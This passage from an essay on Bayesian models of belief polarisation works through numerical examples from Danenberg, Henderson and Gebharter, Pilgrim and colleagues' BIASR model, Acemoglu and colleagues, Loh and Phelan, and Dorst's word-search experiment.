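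Unfamiliar evidence provides a clearer test. If people's opinions about deterrence rest on near misses, and they then read conflicting findings from neuroscience and from experiments on risk-taking, their reactions should be largely unrelated to their existing opinions. Some pairs of people would polarise, but the population would not. Confirmation bias predicts polarisation whether or not the evidence is familiar. Benoît and Dubra cite Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, who found polarisation over capital punishment but not over affirmative action, where they thought the arguments might have been less familiar. This is weak support, because the polarisation over capital punishment appeared only in people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed.

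### Two issues that go together

In these models, the answer to the second question affects how the evidence bears on the first, and people polarise over only one of the two questions. Danenberg shows that two Bayesians can polarise over both at once.

In his example, Carla and Dan are unsure whether the best economic policy is liberal or conservative, and likewise for immigration policy. They then learn that the best policies on the two issues are either both liberal or both conservative. This signal is equally probable in either case.

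| Best policies | Carla before | Carla after | Dan before | Dan after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both liberal | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Liberal on the economy only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Liberal on immigration only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both conservative | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Total for a liberal economic policy | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Total for a liberal immigration policy | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

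Carla has moved further to the liberal side on each issue and Dan further to the conservative side. As with the failed tax rate, the evidence does not show which side is right. Carla still considers "both liberal" three times as likely as "both conservative", as she did at the start. The signal has ruled out the mixed combinations, which had moderated their views on each issue.

Neither of them could have predicted this, because each gave a probability of 1/2 to learning that the issues go together. If they had instead learned that the issues go in opposite directions, both would have moved to 1/2 on each issue and would no longer have disagreed.

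The polarisation can also be permanent. If all future evidence bears only on whether the issues go together, it will never distinguish "both liberal" from "both conservative". Danenberg characterises the information that can polarise people permanently when there are two issues with any number of positions on each. The information must leave the extreme positions on each issue possible. It must not clearly indicate that the truth is high or low overall, or imply that a high position on one issue always comes with a low position on the other. With two positions per issue, only the news that the issues go together meets these conditions. With more positions, other information can too.

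Danenberg also proves that Bayes' rule limits stronger kinds of polarisation. One kind concerns whether the truth lies above given points on several issues together. Carla and Dan do not polarise in this sense, since each becomes more confident that both best policies are conservative. They could do so after a different signal, one that is impossible if one answer is liberal and the other conservative, and twice as probable if both are liberal as if both are conservative.

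| Credence | Carla before | Carla after | Dan before | Dan after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both liberal | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Mixed, either way | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both conservative | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

If each of them initially splits their credence in mixed answers equally, they now polarise on each issue and on whether both answers are conservative. But Danenberg proves that polarisation of this kind is always temporary. Here, the signal has different probabilities under the two remaining combinations, so enough such signals will reveal which is correct.

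The most demanding kind of polarisation also covers questions such as whether at least one of the best policies is conservative. Dan's credence that at least one is has fallen from 0.95 to 0.78, although his beliefs have otherwise become more conservative. Danenberg proves that no signal can polarise two Bayesians by this standard, even briefly. This extends the result of Baliga and colleagues to several issues. Survey questions usually cover one issue at a time, so surveys measure the kind of polarisation that Bayesians can display.

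### Plausible beliefs and fitted ones

These models show that polarisation is compatible with Bayes' rule. Whether they explain any actual case depends on what people believe about the second question, and researchers have often chosen those beliefs already knowing the result they were trying to explain. Jern and colleagues acknowledge this, presenting their accounts of earlier experiments as possibilities that the data cannot rule out. They give two quite different accounts of the death-penalty experiment.

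Jern and colleagues' account of Batson's 1975 experiment, in which Christians became firmer in their faith after reading a report of evidence against it, is the least convincing. They treat the report as an instance of Christians having their faith challenged. They suppose that if Jesus was the son of God, people with a Christian outlook expect such challenges 60% of the time and people with a secular outlook expect them 1% of the time. If he was not, both expect them 40% of the time. With these numbers, a believer's credence that Jesus was the son of God rises from 0.82 to 0.87 and a sceptic's falls from 0.18 to 0.14. But it is hard to see why a secular person would think challenges to Christianity almost impossible if it were true. The model also leaves out the content of the report.

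Danenberg's example makes fewer psychological assumptions, but it requires people to learn that the *best* policies go together. He notes that American politicians' views have become more polarised and more closely aligned across issues since the 1970s, and suggests that a growing public understanding of ideology could connect the two trends. But someone who notices that economic liberals tend to be liberal on immigration has learned about people's opinions. Party loyalty could produce the same pattern even if mixed policies were no worse, and then she would have no reason to rule them out.

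The explanation of Plous's results has better support because he measured the background belief rather than leaving others to assume it. An experiment could also show which way the causation runs. Researchers could give randomly chosen people information about the importance of safeguards, without mentioning nuclear weapons, and then show everyone the same near miss. If background beliefs determine how people read the evidence, the people given the information should find the near miss more reassuring than the others do, whatever they thought of deterrence beforehand. To reduce real disagreements, Benoît and Dubra similarly recommend bringing people closer to agreement on the second question before giving them more evidence on the first.

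Bayes' rule also excludes some changes in belief, whatever a person's background beliefs. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green, which no prior makes rational. The same limit applies to Carla when she thinks the experts are against her. Two conflicting studies raise her credence in deterrence from 0.80 to 0.88, but if she knows in advance that they will conflict, her credence should already be 0.88.

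## Disagreement about how far to trust the evidence

With almost every piece of evidence, people also have to judge whether the source is reliable. A Bayesian judges the source and the claim together, because a report changes her opinion of whoever made it. People who read the same reports can therefore come to trust different sources, which can lead them to disagree about other questions.

### Learning about a claim and its source at once

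Suppose a reliable newspaper always reports the truth, while an unreliable one reports that a claim is true with probability 0.5, whether or not it is. Ann's credence in a claim is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.2. Each has a credence of 0.5 that a particular paper is reliable, and the paper then reports that the claim is true.

| Possibility | Ann before | Ann after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
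| True claim, reliable paper | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| True claim, unreliable paper | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| False claim, reliable paper | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| False claim, unreliable paper | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Total for the claim | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Total for the paper being reliable | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The report triples both people's odds on the claim, so both move towards it, but they polarise about the paper's reliability. A reliable paper would have made this report only if the claim were true, which Ben thought 20% likely and Ann 80%. An unreliable paper had a 50% chance of making it. The likelihood ratio in favour of reliability is therefore 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for Ben, whose trust in the paper falls, and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for Ann, whose trust rises. In this model, a report lowers a person's trust in its source if the probability they gave the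 claim was lower than the probability that an unreliable source would make the report.

A report can also lower trust in its source because it was unlikely whether or not the claim is true. Noor and Yang give the example of a text message in which a sibling asks for money. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 20% chance that her brother needs money. The probability that he would text her to ask for it is 0.5 if he needs it and 0.05 if he doesn't. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that a scammer, who would certainly send such a message, is using his number. When the text arrives, her credence that he needs money rises from 0.2 to 0.68, while her credence that the message is a scam rises from 0.01 to only 0.07.

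If Carla's brother rarely texts, the probabilities that he would send this message if he needs money and if he doesn't might both be a hundred times smaller. Their ratio would still be 10, so someone who never considered a scam would still reach a credence of 0.71. But Carla's credence that he needs money rises only to 0.26, because her credence that the message is a scam is now 0.88. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which people updated less, on average, when a signal was rarer under both hypotheses but had the same likelihood ratio.

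### Conflicting reports and unequal trust

Henderson and Gebharter (2021), in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, work out when this kind of updating can polarise two people. They assume, as in the newspaper example, that a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one reports without regard to the truth. Two conflicting reports from different sources can then polarise people about the claim, but a single report cannot, because everyone who gives the source any chance of being reliable moves towards what it reports.

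Ann and Ben are now jurors. A police report points to the defendant's guilt and a forensic report points away from it. Ann has a credence of 0.6 that the police are reliable and 0.4 that the forensic laboratory is, while Ben's credences are the other way round. An unreliable source would point to guilt 40% of the time. These numbers come from Henderson and Gebharter's illustration. They give the two reports together a likelihood ratio of 2.25 for Ann and 0.76 for Ben.

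| Initial credence in guilt | Ann after both reports | Ben after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 0.75, Ben 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Both 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Ann 0.25, Ben 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Different levels of trust can polarise Ann and Ben even if they start with the same view of the defendant. If Ann trusted each source as much as Ben did, they would not polarise, even if they started with different views. It also matters that each juror trusts one source more than the other. If Ann were 90% confident in both sources and Ben only 10% confident in both, they would move by different amounts but in the same direction.

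The model does not connect a person's opinion with the sources she trusts. Henderson and Gebharter calculate that if every combination of trust were equally likely, two people who start with different views would polarise at most a quarter of the time. They note that this fits Kuhn and Lao's finding that polarisation is infrequent. But it also means that the model explains polarisation between some pairs of people and not between whole camps.

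When people update jointly on a claim and the reliability of its sources, disagreement about the claim can lead them to trust different sources. Ann and Ben again have credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in a claim, and they follow two newspapers, the Herald and the Gazette. Both start with a credence of 0.5 that the Herald is reliable, and the same for the Gazette. The Herald reports that the claim is true and the Gazette that it is false. The reports cancel out, so neither person's credence in the claim changes. But Ann's trust in the Herald rises to 0.53 and her trust in the Gazette falls to 0.13, while Ben's trust changes the opposite way.

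The papers then contradict each other about an unrelated claim, in which Ann and Ben both have a credence of 0.5. The Herald reports that it is true, and Ann's credence rises to 0.70 while Ben's falls to 0.30. If the papers keep repeating these reports, and an unreliable paper's reports are independent of one another, Ann's credence approaches 0.80 and Ben's approaches 0.20. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, but their earlier disagreement has led them to disagree about a claim on which they had agreed.

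Henderson and Gebharter doubt that their model explains the 1979 death-penalty experiment. The students read about two unfamiliar studies presented in the same way, so they had no prior reason to trust one more than the other. Joint updating would explain why each camp gave the unwelcome study a lower rating, but not why the two camps' views moved apart.

### Forgetting why a source seemed reliable

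Exact updating requires people to remember how their beliefs about claims and sources depend on each other. After the first newspaper report, for instance, Ann should remember that if the claim is false, the newspaper is unreliable. Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues argue in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (2024) that nobody could remember all such connections. Three hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10⁹⁰ combinations of answers, but storing a separate credence for each answer to each question takes only 600 numbers.

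Their model is called BIASR, for "Bayesian updating with an Independence Approximation and Source Reliability". The agent goes through the same steps for each report:

1. She updates her credences in the claim and in the source together, exactly as Bayes' rule requires.
2. She stores her total credence in the claim and her total credence that the source is reliable.
3. When the next report arrives, she treats these two credences as independent.

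Only the third step departs from exact updating. Suppose a reliable source is right 75% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time, and Ann starts with a credence of 0.8 that the claim is true and 0.5 that the source is reliable. After one supporting report, her credence that the claim is false and the source unreliable should be 0.087, but she gets 0.057 if she multiplies her stored credences in each. She gives this possibility too little weight, and the error grows with each report.

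The next table uses the same numbers. Ann and Ben both start with a credence of 0.5 that each of two sources is reliable. They hear five reports for the claim from the first source, then five against it from the second.

| Credence in the claim | Ann, exact | Ann, BIASR | Ben, exact | Ben, BIASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reports | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After five reports for it | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
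| After five more against it | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Under BIASR, Ann ends with a credence of 0.85 that the supporting source is reliable and 0.04 that the opposing one is. She first uses her belief in the claim to judge the sources, then uses those judgements to strengthen the belief, forgetting that the judgements came from it. The two people polarise even though they began with the same trust in both sources. Exact Bayesians who began that way could not polarise in this example.

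Pilgrim and colleagues show that the model produces five patterns that psychologists associate with confirmation bias. People rate sources that agree with them as more reliable, give too little weight to sources that disagree, and polarise. They also cling to early impressions. Someone who starts at 0.5 and hears the ten reports in the table ends at 0.81, but she would end at 0.19 if the opposing reports came first. People also prefer to consult sources that agree with them, because they expect to learn more from a source they trust. Exact updating also produces lower ratings for sources that disagree and a slight preference for sources that agree, but the order of the reports would make no difference.

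The model predicts less bias when people consider all the evidence together. Pilgrim and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that fit this prediction. In Redlawsk's simulated election (2002), negative information about a favoured candidate raised people's ratings of that candidate if they evaluated each item as it came, but lowered them if they had been told to remember the information and expect to justify their choice. Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) found that people favoured a restaurant whose best feature they read about early, but only when they saw the features one at a time.

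Both experiments predate the model, so they support it only modestly. Redlawsk attributed his result to motivation, because people who expect to justify a choice may try harder to be accurate. Pilgrim and colleagues could reproduce that result only by also assuming that unreliable sources are wrong more often than right.

### Small doubts and unlimited evidence

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that more evidence may not settle how reliable a source is or whether its claims are true, even for exact Bayesians with only slight doubts about what the evidence means.

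In their simplest example, either A or B is true, and two people watch an endless series of signals, each of which is an "a" or a "b". Ann has a credence of 1/3 in A and Ben has 2/3. Ann is 99% sure that the share of signals matching the truth will be within half a percentage point of 70%, and Ben is 99% sure that it will be within half a percentage point of 72%. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the signals are uninformative, in which case any share of a's is as likely under A as under B.

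| Share of a's in the long run | Ann's credence in A | Ben's credence in A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 28% | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

If 70% of the signals are a's, Ann multiplies her odds on A by about 9,900. This share is outside the range Ben expected under either hypothesis, so he concludes that the signals are uninformative and keeps his prior. Ann is 99% sure in advance that she will learn the truth and Ben will not, while Ben expects the reverse. Whatever share they see, their probabilities for A end up at least 0.33 apart. This remains true even if their doubts shrink towards zero and their expected shares move closer together, provided the ranges they consider likely do not overlap.

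If Ann and Ben had no doubts about how the signals arise, they would agree. Ben would be certain that the true share was either 72% or 28%, so he would attribute the observed 70% to chance and conclude that A was true. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls such certainty dogmatic. Their disagreement is consistent with the usual convergence theorems, because their doubts prevent them from identifying the truth from the signals. They still come to agree about the share of a's among future signals, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies.

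Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for any model without doubts, some way of adding vanishingly small doubts makes lasting disagreement almost certain. But agreement survives small doubts if the evidence that Ann expects to convince her would also convince Ben. Whether it would can depend on how Ben's doubts are distributed.

Suppose Ann expects 80% of signals to match the truth and Ben expects 60%. If A is true, Ann expects 80% a's. That is 20 points above the share Ben expects if A is true, and 40 points above the share he expects if B is true. If Ben's uncertainty about the share follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, seeing 80% a's favours A by about 400 to 1. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it favours A by about 26 billion to 1. As his uncertainty about the share shrinks, he therefore becomes as convinced of A as Ann is.

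Other distributions have thicker tails, which make large errors more likely. If the probability of an error falls with the square of its size, an error of 20 points is four times as likely as one of 40, however small Ben's overall doubts are. Starting from 0.5, he reaches only 0.80, while Ann becomes almost certain. Thick tails arise naturally when people do not know how large the errors might be. In this version, though, the gap between their beliefs disappears as the shares they expect move closer together.

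Oddly, in the simplest example, more signals for A can make a person less confident in A. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this with the case of a university president considering a candidate for promotion. A few more papers in a supposedly exceptional journal would impress her, but 2,000 more would make her doubt that the journal was exceptional. It is harder to accept that 70% is decisive for Ann while 71% is uninformative. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that lasting disagreement is possible, but no longer almost certain, if more a's never count against A. They also find that if the doubts are small enough, people's beliefs become very close and stay close for a long time before they separate, which may matter more in practice.

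### Data too coarse to separate two explanations

People can also fail to reach agreement when they are certain how the evidence arises. *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2017) considers data that combine the effects of two causes. For example, economic output may depend on whether the economy was already strong and whether a government stimulus worked. Good output suggests both, poor output suggests neither, and moderate output suggests one but does not show which.

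Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.7 that the economy was strong and 0.3 that the stimulus worked, while Ben's credences are 0.3 and 0.7. If moderate output means that exactly one of these claims is true, Ann and Ben polarise on both questions after observing it once. Ann's credences move to 0.84 and 0.16, and Ben's move to 0.16 and 0.84.

In the repeated version, each cause succeeds or fails in every period, and people see only the number of successes. A cause succeeds more often in a good state than in a bad one. Suppose one cause is good and the other bad, and that the two would succeed equally often if they were in the same state. Loh and Phelan prove that each person then becomes certain that the good cause is the one they initially thought more likely to be good, so people who started with opposite rankings become certain of opposite answers.

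This certainty depends on the same shortcut as BIASR, in which the agents store a separate credence for each cause and forget how the two are connected. Suppose Ann begins with independent credences of 0.6 that the first cause is good and 0.4 that the second is. If she updated exactly, she would learn that only one of them is good, but her credence that it is the first would settle at 0.69. Someone with the opposite priors would settle at 0.31. With only coarse data, the two would disagree forever, but neither would be certain which cause is good.

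If the two causes have different success rates, an exact Bayesian would usually learn the truth from the number of successes in the long run. Loh and Phelan's agents may still become certain of a falsehood. For about 27% of combinations of success rates, this can happen from some starting beliefs. For about 8%, it can happen to anyone who initially ranks the causes in the wrong order. If both causes are good or both are bad, everyone learns the truth.

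### When mixed evidence seems to confirm

Noor and Yang ask when someone who does not fully trust a source will read two reports, one on each side, as support for her view. In their model, she combines the source's own account of how it works with an alternative theory, weighting each by how much she trusts it. She then applies Bayes' rule to the result.

Suppose a source says it is right 80% of the time. Ann has a credence of 0.8 in a claim, and Ben has a credence of 0.2. Both give the source's account of itself a credence of 2/3. Otherwise, Ann suspects that the source always reports against the claim, while Ben suspects that it always reports in favour. Both apply these probabilities separately to each report. They then receive one favourable and one unfavourable report. For Ann, a favourable report has a probability of 0.53 if the claim is true and 0.13 if it is false. A mixed pair is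 most likely when the two kinds of report are about equally common, which Ann expects if the claim is true. The pair therefore supports the claim for her, with a likelihood ratio of 2.15. For Ben the ratio is 0.46. Ann's credence rises to 0.90 and Ben's falls to 0.10.

Noor and Yang prove that opposed people can both read mixed evidence this way only if their alternative theories differ. If Ann and Ben had the same suspicions and trusted the source's account equally, they would assign the evidence the same likelihood ratio. The model therefore needs an explanation of why each camp suspects the source of favouring the other side. Jern and colleagues' account of the death-penalty experiment similarly doesn't explain why each camp thinks the experts oppose its view.

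### Bias or inference

Trusting a source less because it said something improbable is a valid inference. Pilgrim and colleagues follow other psychologists in calling this "biased evaluation", but accept that it can be rational. They treat bias as a departure from a specified model of rational updating, so whether a behaviour counts as biased depends on the model.

Under exact updating, however, an unwelcome report from a doubtful source should still lower a person's credence a little, unless she thinks the source may be worse than chance. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulation of the Redlawsk experiment, a reliable source is right 75% of the time and an unreliable one 35% of the time. With those numbers, criticism of a candidate should lower a voter's opinion of that candidate if her credence that the critic is reliable is above 0.375, and raise it if her credence is below that.

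A person can stay within this limit and still trust a good source too little. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, but Ann thinks it equally likely that the source is that accurate or no better than a coin toss. She treats each report as 65% accurate. If her credence in a claim is 0.90, a supporting report raises it to 0.94 and an opposing one lowers it to 0.83. Someone with the same prior who knew the source's true accuracy would expect Ann's credence to average 0.91 after the report. This is confirmation bias by one of Noor and Yang's definitions, since her credence rises on average. It rises because supporting reports arrive more often than she expects. Yet her only mistake is to underestimate the source, which makes her react too weakly to both kinds of report.

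It is hard to judge whether such distrust is justified when the disputed claim is the only evidence about the source. Ann and Ben disagreed about the Herald and the Gazette because they had only that claim to judge the papers by. Suppose they then learn that the Herald was right about five unrelated questions whose answers are now beyond dispute. An unreliable paper would get all five right only one time in 32. Ben's trust in the Herald rises from 0.13 to 0.83, and his credence in the original claim from 0.20 to 0.84. Ann's credence in the claim rises to 0.99. Checking the Herald's record reduces their disagreement only if both accept that those five questions are settled.

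## Dorst's argument from evidence that is hard to read

Reading contradictory newspapers can make the beliefs of two exact Bayesians diverge, but neither can predict which way her own beliefs will move. Dorst argues that people often can predict this about themselves. He once had books by Thomas Piketty and Steven Pinker on his shelf, and could easily predict that reading Piketty would make him less optimistic about the economic system and that reading Pinker would make him more optimistic. Under the martingale property, a Bayesian cannot have such expectations. Dorst concludes that either people who have them are irrational or the standard Bayesian account of rationality is wrong, and he argues for the second.

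### Opinions that people can predict

Dorst's other examples include the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Cohen had no view on whether philosophers can sharply separate truths of meaning from truths of fact. Most students at Oxford thought this was possible and most at Harvard thought it wasn't, so once he had chosen a school, he could predict how his opinion would move, even though the choice gave him no evidence about who was right.

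Dorst distinguishes two strengths of prediction. Polarisation is "expectable" if people's estimates of their future rational credences, averaged over everything that might happen, are further apart than their present credences. It is "predictable" if they can be confident of a large shift. Either violates the martingale property.

It is hard to prove that people's opinions violate it. Going to college makes some students more conservative (16.8% in one study, while 30.3% became more liberal), and a reader of Dorst's blog pointed out that people with liberal leanings may be more likely to go. In *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian*, Dorst therefore argues from the fact that Americans' opinions on separate issues are now correlated.

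Nathan is about to form his political opinions. He has a credence of 0.5 that abortion is wrong and 0.5 that guns increase safety, and he considers the two claims unrelated. His credence that they are both true or both false is therefore 0.5. He thinks there is at least a 40% chance that he will become a Republican who is 70% confident that both are true, and at least a 40% chance that he will become a Democrat who is 70% confident that both are false. His expected future credence that the claims are both true or both false is then at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

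Nathan could escape this by suspecting from the start that a party which is right about abortion is probably right about guns too. Dorst has a more general argument to meet that reply. It uses the covariance of the two claims, which is a person's credence in both minus the product of her credences in each. For anyone who satisfies the martingale property:

present covariance = expected future covariance + covariance of the future credences

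Dorst assumes that Nathan does not expect the covariance to fall and does expect his future opinions on the two issues to be correlated, as other people's are. The right-hand side must then be larger than the left, which is a contradiction.

The first assumption can fail in an ordinary way, although Dorst thinks both are obviously correct. Suppose Nathan believes that one party is right about most things but has no idea which. His credence in each of two claims would be 0.7 if he learned that it was the Republicans and 0.3 if he learned that it was the Democrats. He starts with a credence of 0.5 in each claim and 0.58 that they are either both true or both false. When he finds out which party to trust, his credences in the two claims move in the same direction and the 0.58 does not change. The covariance falls from 0.04 to 0, because the claims were correlated only through his uncertainty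 about the parties. Packaged opinions are therefore compatible with Bayes' rule, at least for people who begin with a view like Nathan's. Dorst's simpler examples, such as the two books, do not depend on this argument.

### The word search

Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure how one should respond to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a related example, in which a pilot in an unpressurised plane is working out whether she has enough fuel. Thin air may have affected her reasoning, so she has grounds to doubt her answer even if her arithmetic is correct. In *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2018), Dorst argues that rational uncertainty about what to think is pervasive.

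His main illustration is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows Haley a string of letters with gaps. If the coin landed heads, the string can be completed to make an English word, as P?A?ET can become PLANET, and if it landed tails, it can't, as with P?G?ER. Haley knows these rules. She looks at the string for seven seconds, then states her credence that it can be completed, which is also her credence in heads.

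Suppose she finds half of the words that exist and never imagines one that doesn't. There are three possibilities: a word she finds (probability 1/4), a word she misses (1/4) and no word (1/2). On the standard Bayesian treatment, if she finds no word, she learns only that her search failed. She rules out the first possibility, and her credence that there is a word becomes (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

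Dorst objects that Haley has more evidence than that. If she fails to complete ?E?RT and someone then whispers "heart", she may feel that she should have seen it, since she already knew the word. A string can also look like a word before she has worked out which word it is. In his model, a string looks word-like exactly when it has a completion, and Haley is sensitive to this but can't tell for certain whether a string is word-like. After a failed search, her rational credence that there is a word is 2/3 if there is one and 1/3 if there isn't.

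| Outcome | Probability | Standard credence in a word | Dorst's credence in a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| She misses a word | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The average credences after the search are:

- standard: 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.50
- Dorst: 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.58

In Dorst's model, Haley's credence that there is a word rises on average from 0.50 to 0.83 when there is one, and falls only to 0.33 when there isn't. Her expected credence after the search is therefore above 0.50. Yet every possible outcome moves her towards the truth, so she has good reason to do the search. Measured as the squared distance between her credence and the truth, her error averages 0.25 before the search, 0.17 after the standard update and 0.08 after Dorst's.

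This depends on Haley being unable to tell which situation she is in. If she knew that 2/3 was the right credence, she could infer that there was a word and become certain of it. A standard Bayesian who fails to learn something at least learns that she has failed, just as Ben could learn from his friend's silence about the coin. Dorst denies that people can always be sure what they have or haven't learned. He compares this to humility, which a person can have without being sure of it.

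When there is a word and Haley misses it, her credence that there is one is 0.67. But she assigns probability 2/3 to the rational credence being 0.67 and 1/3 to its being 0.33, so her best estimate of it is only 0.56. Oddly, she is more confident than she estimates she should be. Dorst's 2018 paper argues that such mismatches can be rational.

### Many small improvements

Dorst counts an update as rational if the person would rather leave any decision to her updated credences than make it now. He proves that if rational people always know which credences are rational, the updates that pass this test are exactly those that satisfy the martingale property. If rational people can be unsure which credences are rational, some updates pass the test and still move credences in a foreseeable direction. The philosopher Bernhard Salow had already noticed this connection, but concluded that rational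 people cannot be unsure in this way, because they could then foresee which way their opinions would move.

A single search raises Haley's credence by 0.08 on average, which is hardly radicalisation. To get a large and predictable shift, Dorst has her repeat it with many coins:

1. She searches a string and updates as in the table.
2. She forgets the letters but keeps her credence about the coin.
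3. Since she can no longer ask whether the string looked like a word, she settles on that credence and goes on to the next string.

Suppose there are 100 coins, and Haley begins with a credence of 0.46 that more than half landed heads. In a typical run she finds a word in 25 strings, misses the word in 25, and sees 50 strings that have no completion. She is then certain of heads for the 25 words she found, and her credence in heads is 2/3 for each of the 25 she missed and 1/3 for each of the other 50. She expects 58 heads, and her credence that more than half landed heads is about 0.97. Thomas sees strings that have a completion only when the coin lands tails, and his credence in the same claim falls to about 0.02.

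Dorst's main theorem is that, with enough coins, Haley can start out arbitrarily confident that she will end up almost certain that most of them landed heads. At each step, she expects, given her current credences, that the next search will make her more accurate about the coins. At the outset, however, she expects the whole series of searches to leave her badly overconfident.

The argument requires Haley to forget the letters. Dorst proves that if every step passed his test in full, the whole series would pass it too, but she cannot want to hand her decisions to a future self whom she expects to be misled. He therefore relaxes the test to cover only decisions about the questions she should care about, which here are how the coins landed and how the searches went, so forgetting the letters does no harm. He conjectures that predictable polarisation would disappear if she also had to become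 more accurate about which opinions are rational.

Haley and Thomas both expected to disagree, so discovering that they do doesn't bring their opinions back into agreement. Dorst says they could reduce the disagreement by going through the words each has found, but that people seldom have the time or the memory for it. He suggests that political arguments are similar. Two friends may agree about each shooting or act of self-defence they discuss, and still disagree about guns because of hundreds of other cases they can't recall.

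Haley does seem to have a way to avoid this. She knows that she finds about half of the words that exist, and she has found 25, so there were probably about 50. Someone who used only her successes and failures would end with a credence of 0.45 that most of the coins landed heads. Dorst replies that Haley doesn't know which of her 100 credences are too high, and that she should expect lowering any one of them to make it less accurate. But she doesn't need to know which ones are too high to see that together they imply more heads than her successes support.

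### The experiment

Dorst tested the idea on 250 English speakers from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each person received evidence about four coin tosses. Some did word searches, which could be completed if the coin landed heads in one group, or tails in another.

The other participants saw a marble drawn from an urn. For half of them, the urn held one black marble and one of another colour if the coin landed heads, and two non-black marbles if it landed tails. For the rest, heads and tails were reversed. A black marble shows how the coin landed. Any other marble should lower a person's credence that the urn holds a black one from 1/2 to 1/3, as a failed search does on the standard treatment. The urns therefore combine strong and weak evidence in the same way as the word searches, but it is clear how to respond to them.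 If people polarise only because they react too little to weak evidence, they should polarise in both tasks.

| Task | Average final credence in heads, group with strong evidence for heads | Average final credence in heads, group with strong evidence for tails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word search | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 points |
| Urn | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 points |

The gap was significantly larger for the word searches, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 7 to 23 points. Five of Dorst's six main predictions held, but the heads group's credence was not significantly higher after word searches than after urns.

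Dorst also tested the model's central assumption, that people who miss a word can still sense that there is one. Among participants who said they had found nothing, average credence that there was a word was 42% when there was one and 39% when there wasn't, and the difference was not significant. Some of those who said they had found a word were far from certain of it, so Dorst then counted people as having found one only if they were 100% confident. The averages for everyone else became 52% and 45%, a significant difference, but he had not planned this analysis in advance.

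Dorst's model also fits poorly with participants' responses to strings with no completion. Their average credence that a completion existed stayed close to 50%, whereas both his model and the standard one imply that it should drop to 33%. This looks more like the neglect of missing evidence that Enke found. The smaller gap in the urn task counts against neglect as a full explanation, but the gap may be smaller because it is easier to work out what a non-black marble means than to judge one's own skill at word puzzles.

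The participants do not seem to have become more accurate either. Dorst reports that the squared error of each group's average credence fell from 0.25 to 0.17. But this figure leaves out the variation between individuals, and the published means and standard deviations imply that an individual's squared error was still about 0.25 after the search. People would have done as well by answering 50% every time. The experiment shows that a researcher can predict which way people's credences will move in such a task, but it gives little reason to think that they were responding well to their evidence.

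### Where to look for flaws

Dorst applies the model to confirmation bias by treating the search for a flaw in a study like the search for a word. A reader who finds a flaw knows how to interpret the study, but one who finds none may wonder whether she has missed one.

Suppose Carla reads a study that supports the claim that guns increase safety, and her credence in the claim is 0.25 before she scrutinises the study. She thinks the study is equally likely to be flawed or sound, and her credence would be 0.20 if she knew it was flawed and 0.30 if she knew it was sound. If her search works like Haley's, she ends at 0.20 if she finds a flaw, 0.23 if she misses one and 0.27 if there is none. The average is 0.242, so she can expect scrutiny to lower her credence slightly. In the earlier example of one-sided scrutiny, nobody who gave the unexamined study its correct weight could expect such a drop.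 Carla can expect one because finding no flaw reduces her suspicion of a flaw by less than Bayes' rule requires.

Carla must also choose which studies to examine. Dorst argues that people who care only about accuracy will often choose studies that challenge their view. Becoming convinced of a view partly involves learning how to answer the arguments against it, so they are better at finding flaws in opposing arguments, and a search that is more likely to succeed is more useful for accuracy. He compares this with an American who can choose between puzzles in American and British English.

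He checked this reasoning with two sets of simulations. In the first, he generated searches at random and found that agents could usually expect more accuracy from searches in which they were better at spotting real flaws. The greater their advantage with unwelcome studies, the more often they could expect more accuracy from examining those. In the second, two groups started with a credence of 0.5 in a claim and drifted apart as they repeatedly chose which of two studies to examine, always picking the one they expected to make them more accurate. One group was better at finding flaws in studies that supported the claim, and the other in studies that opposed it.

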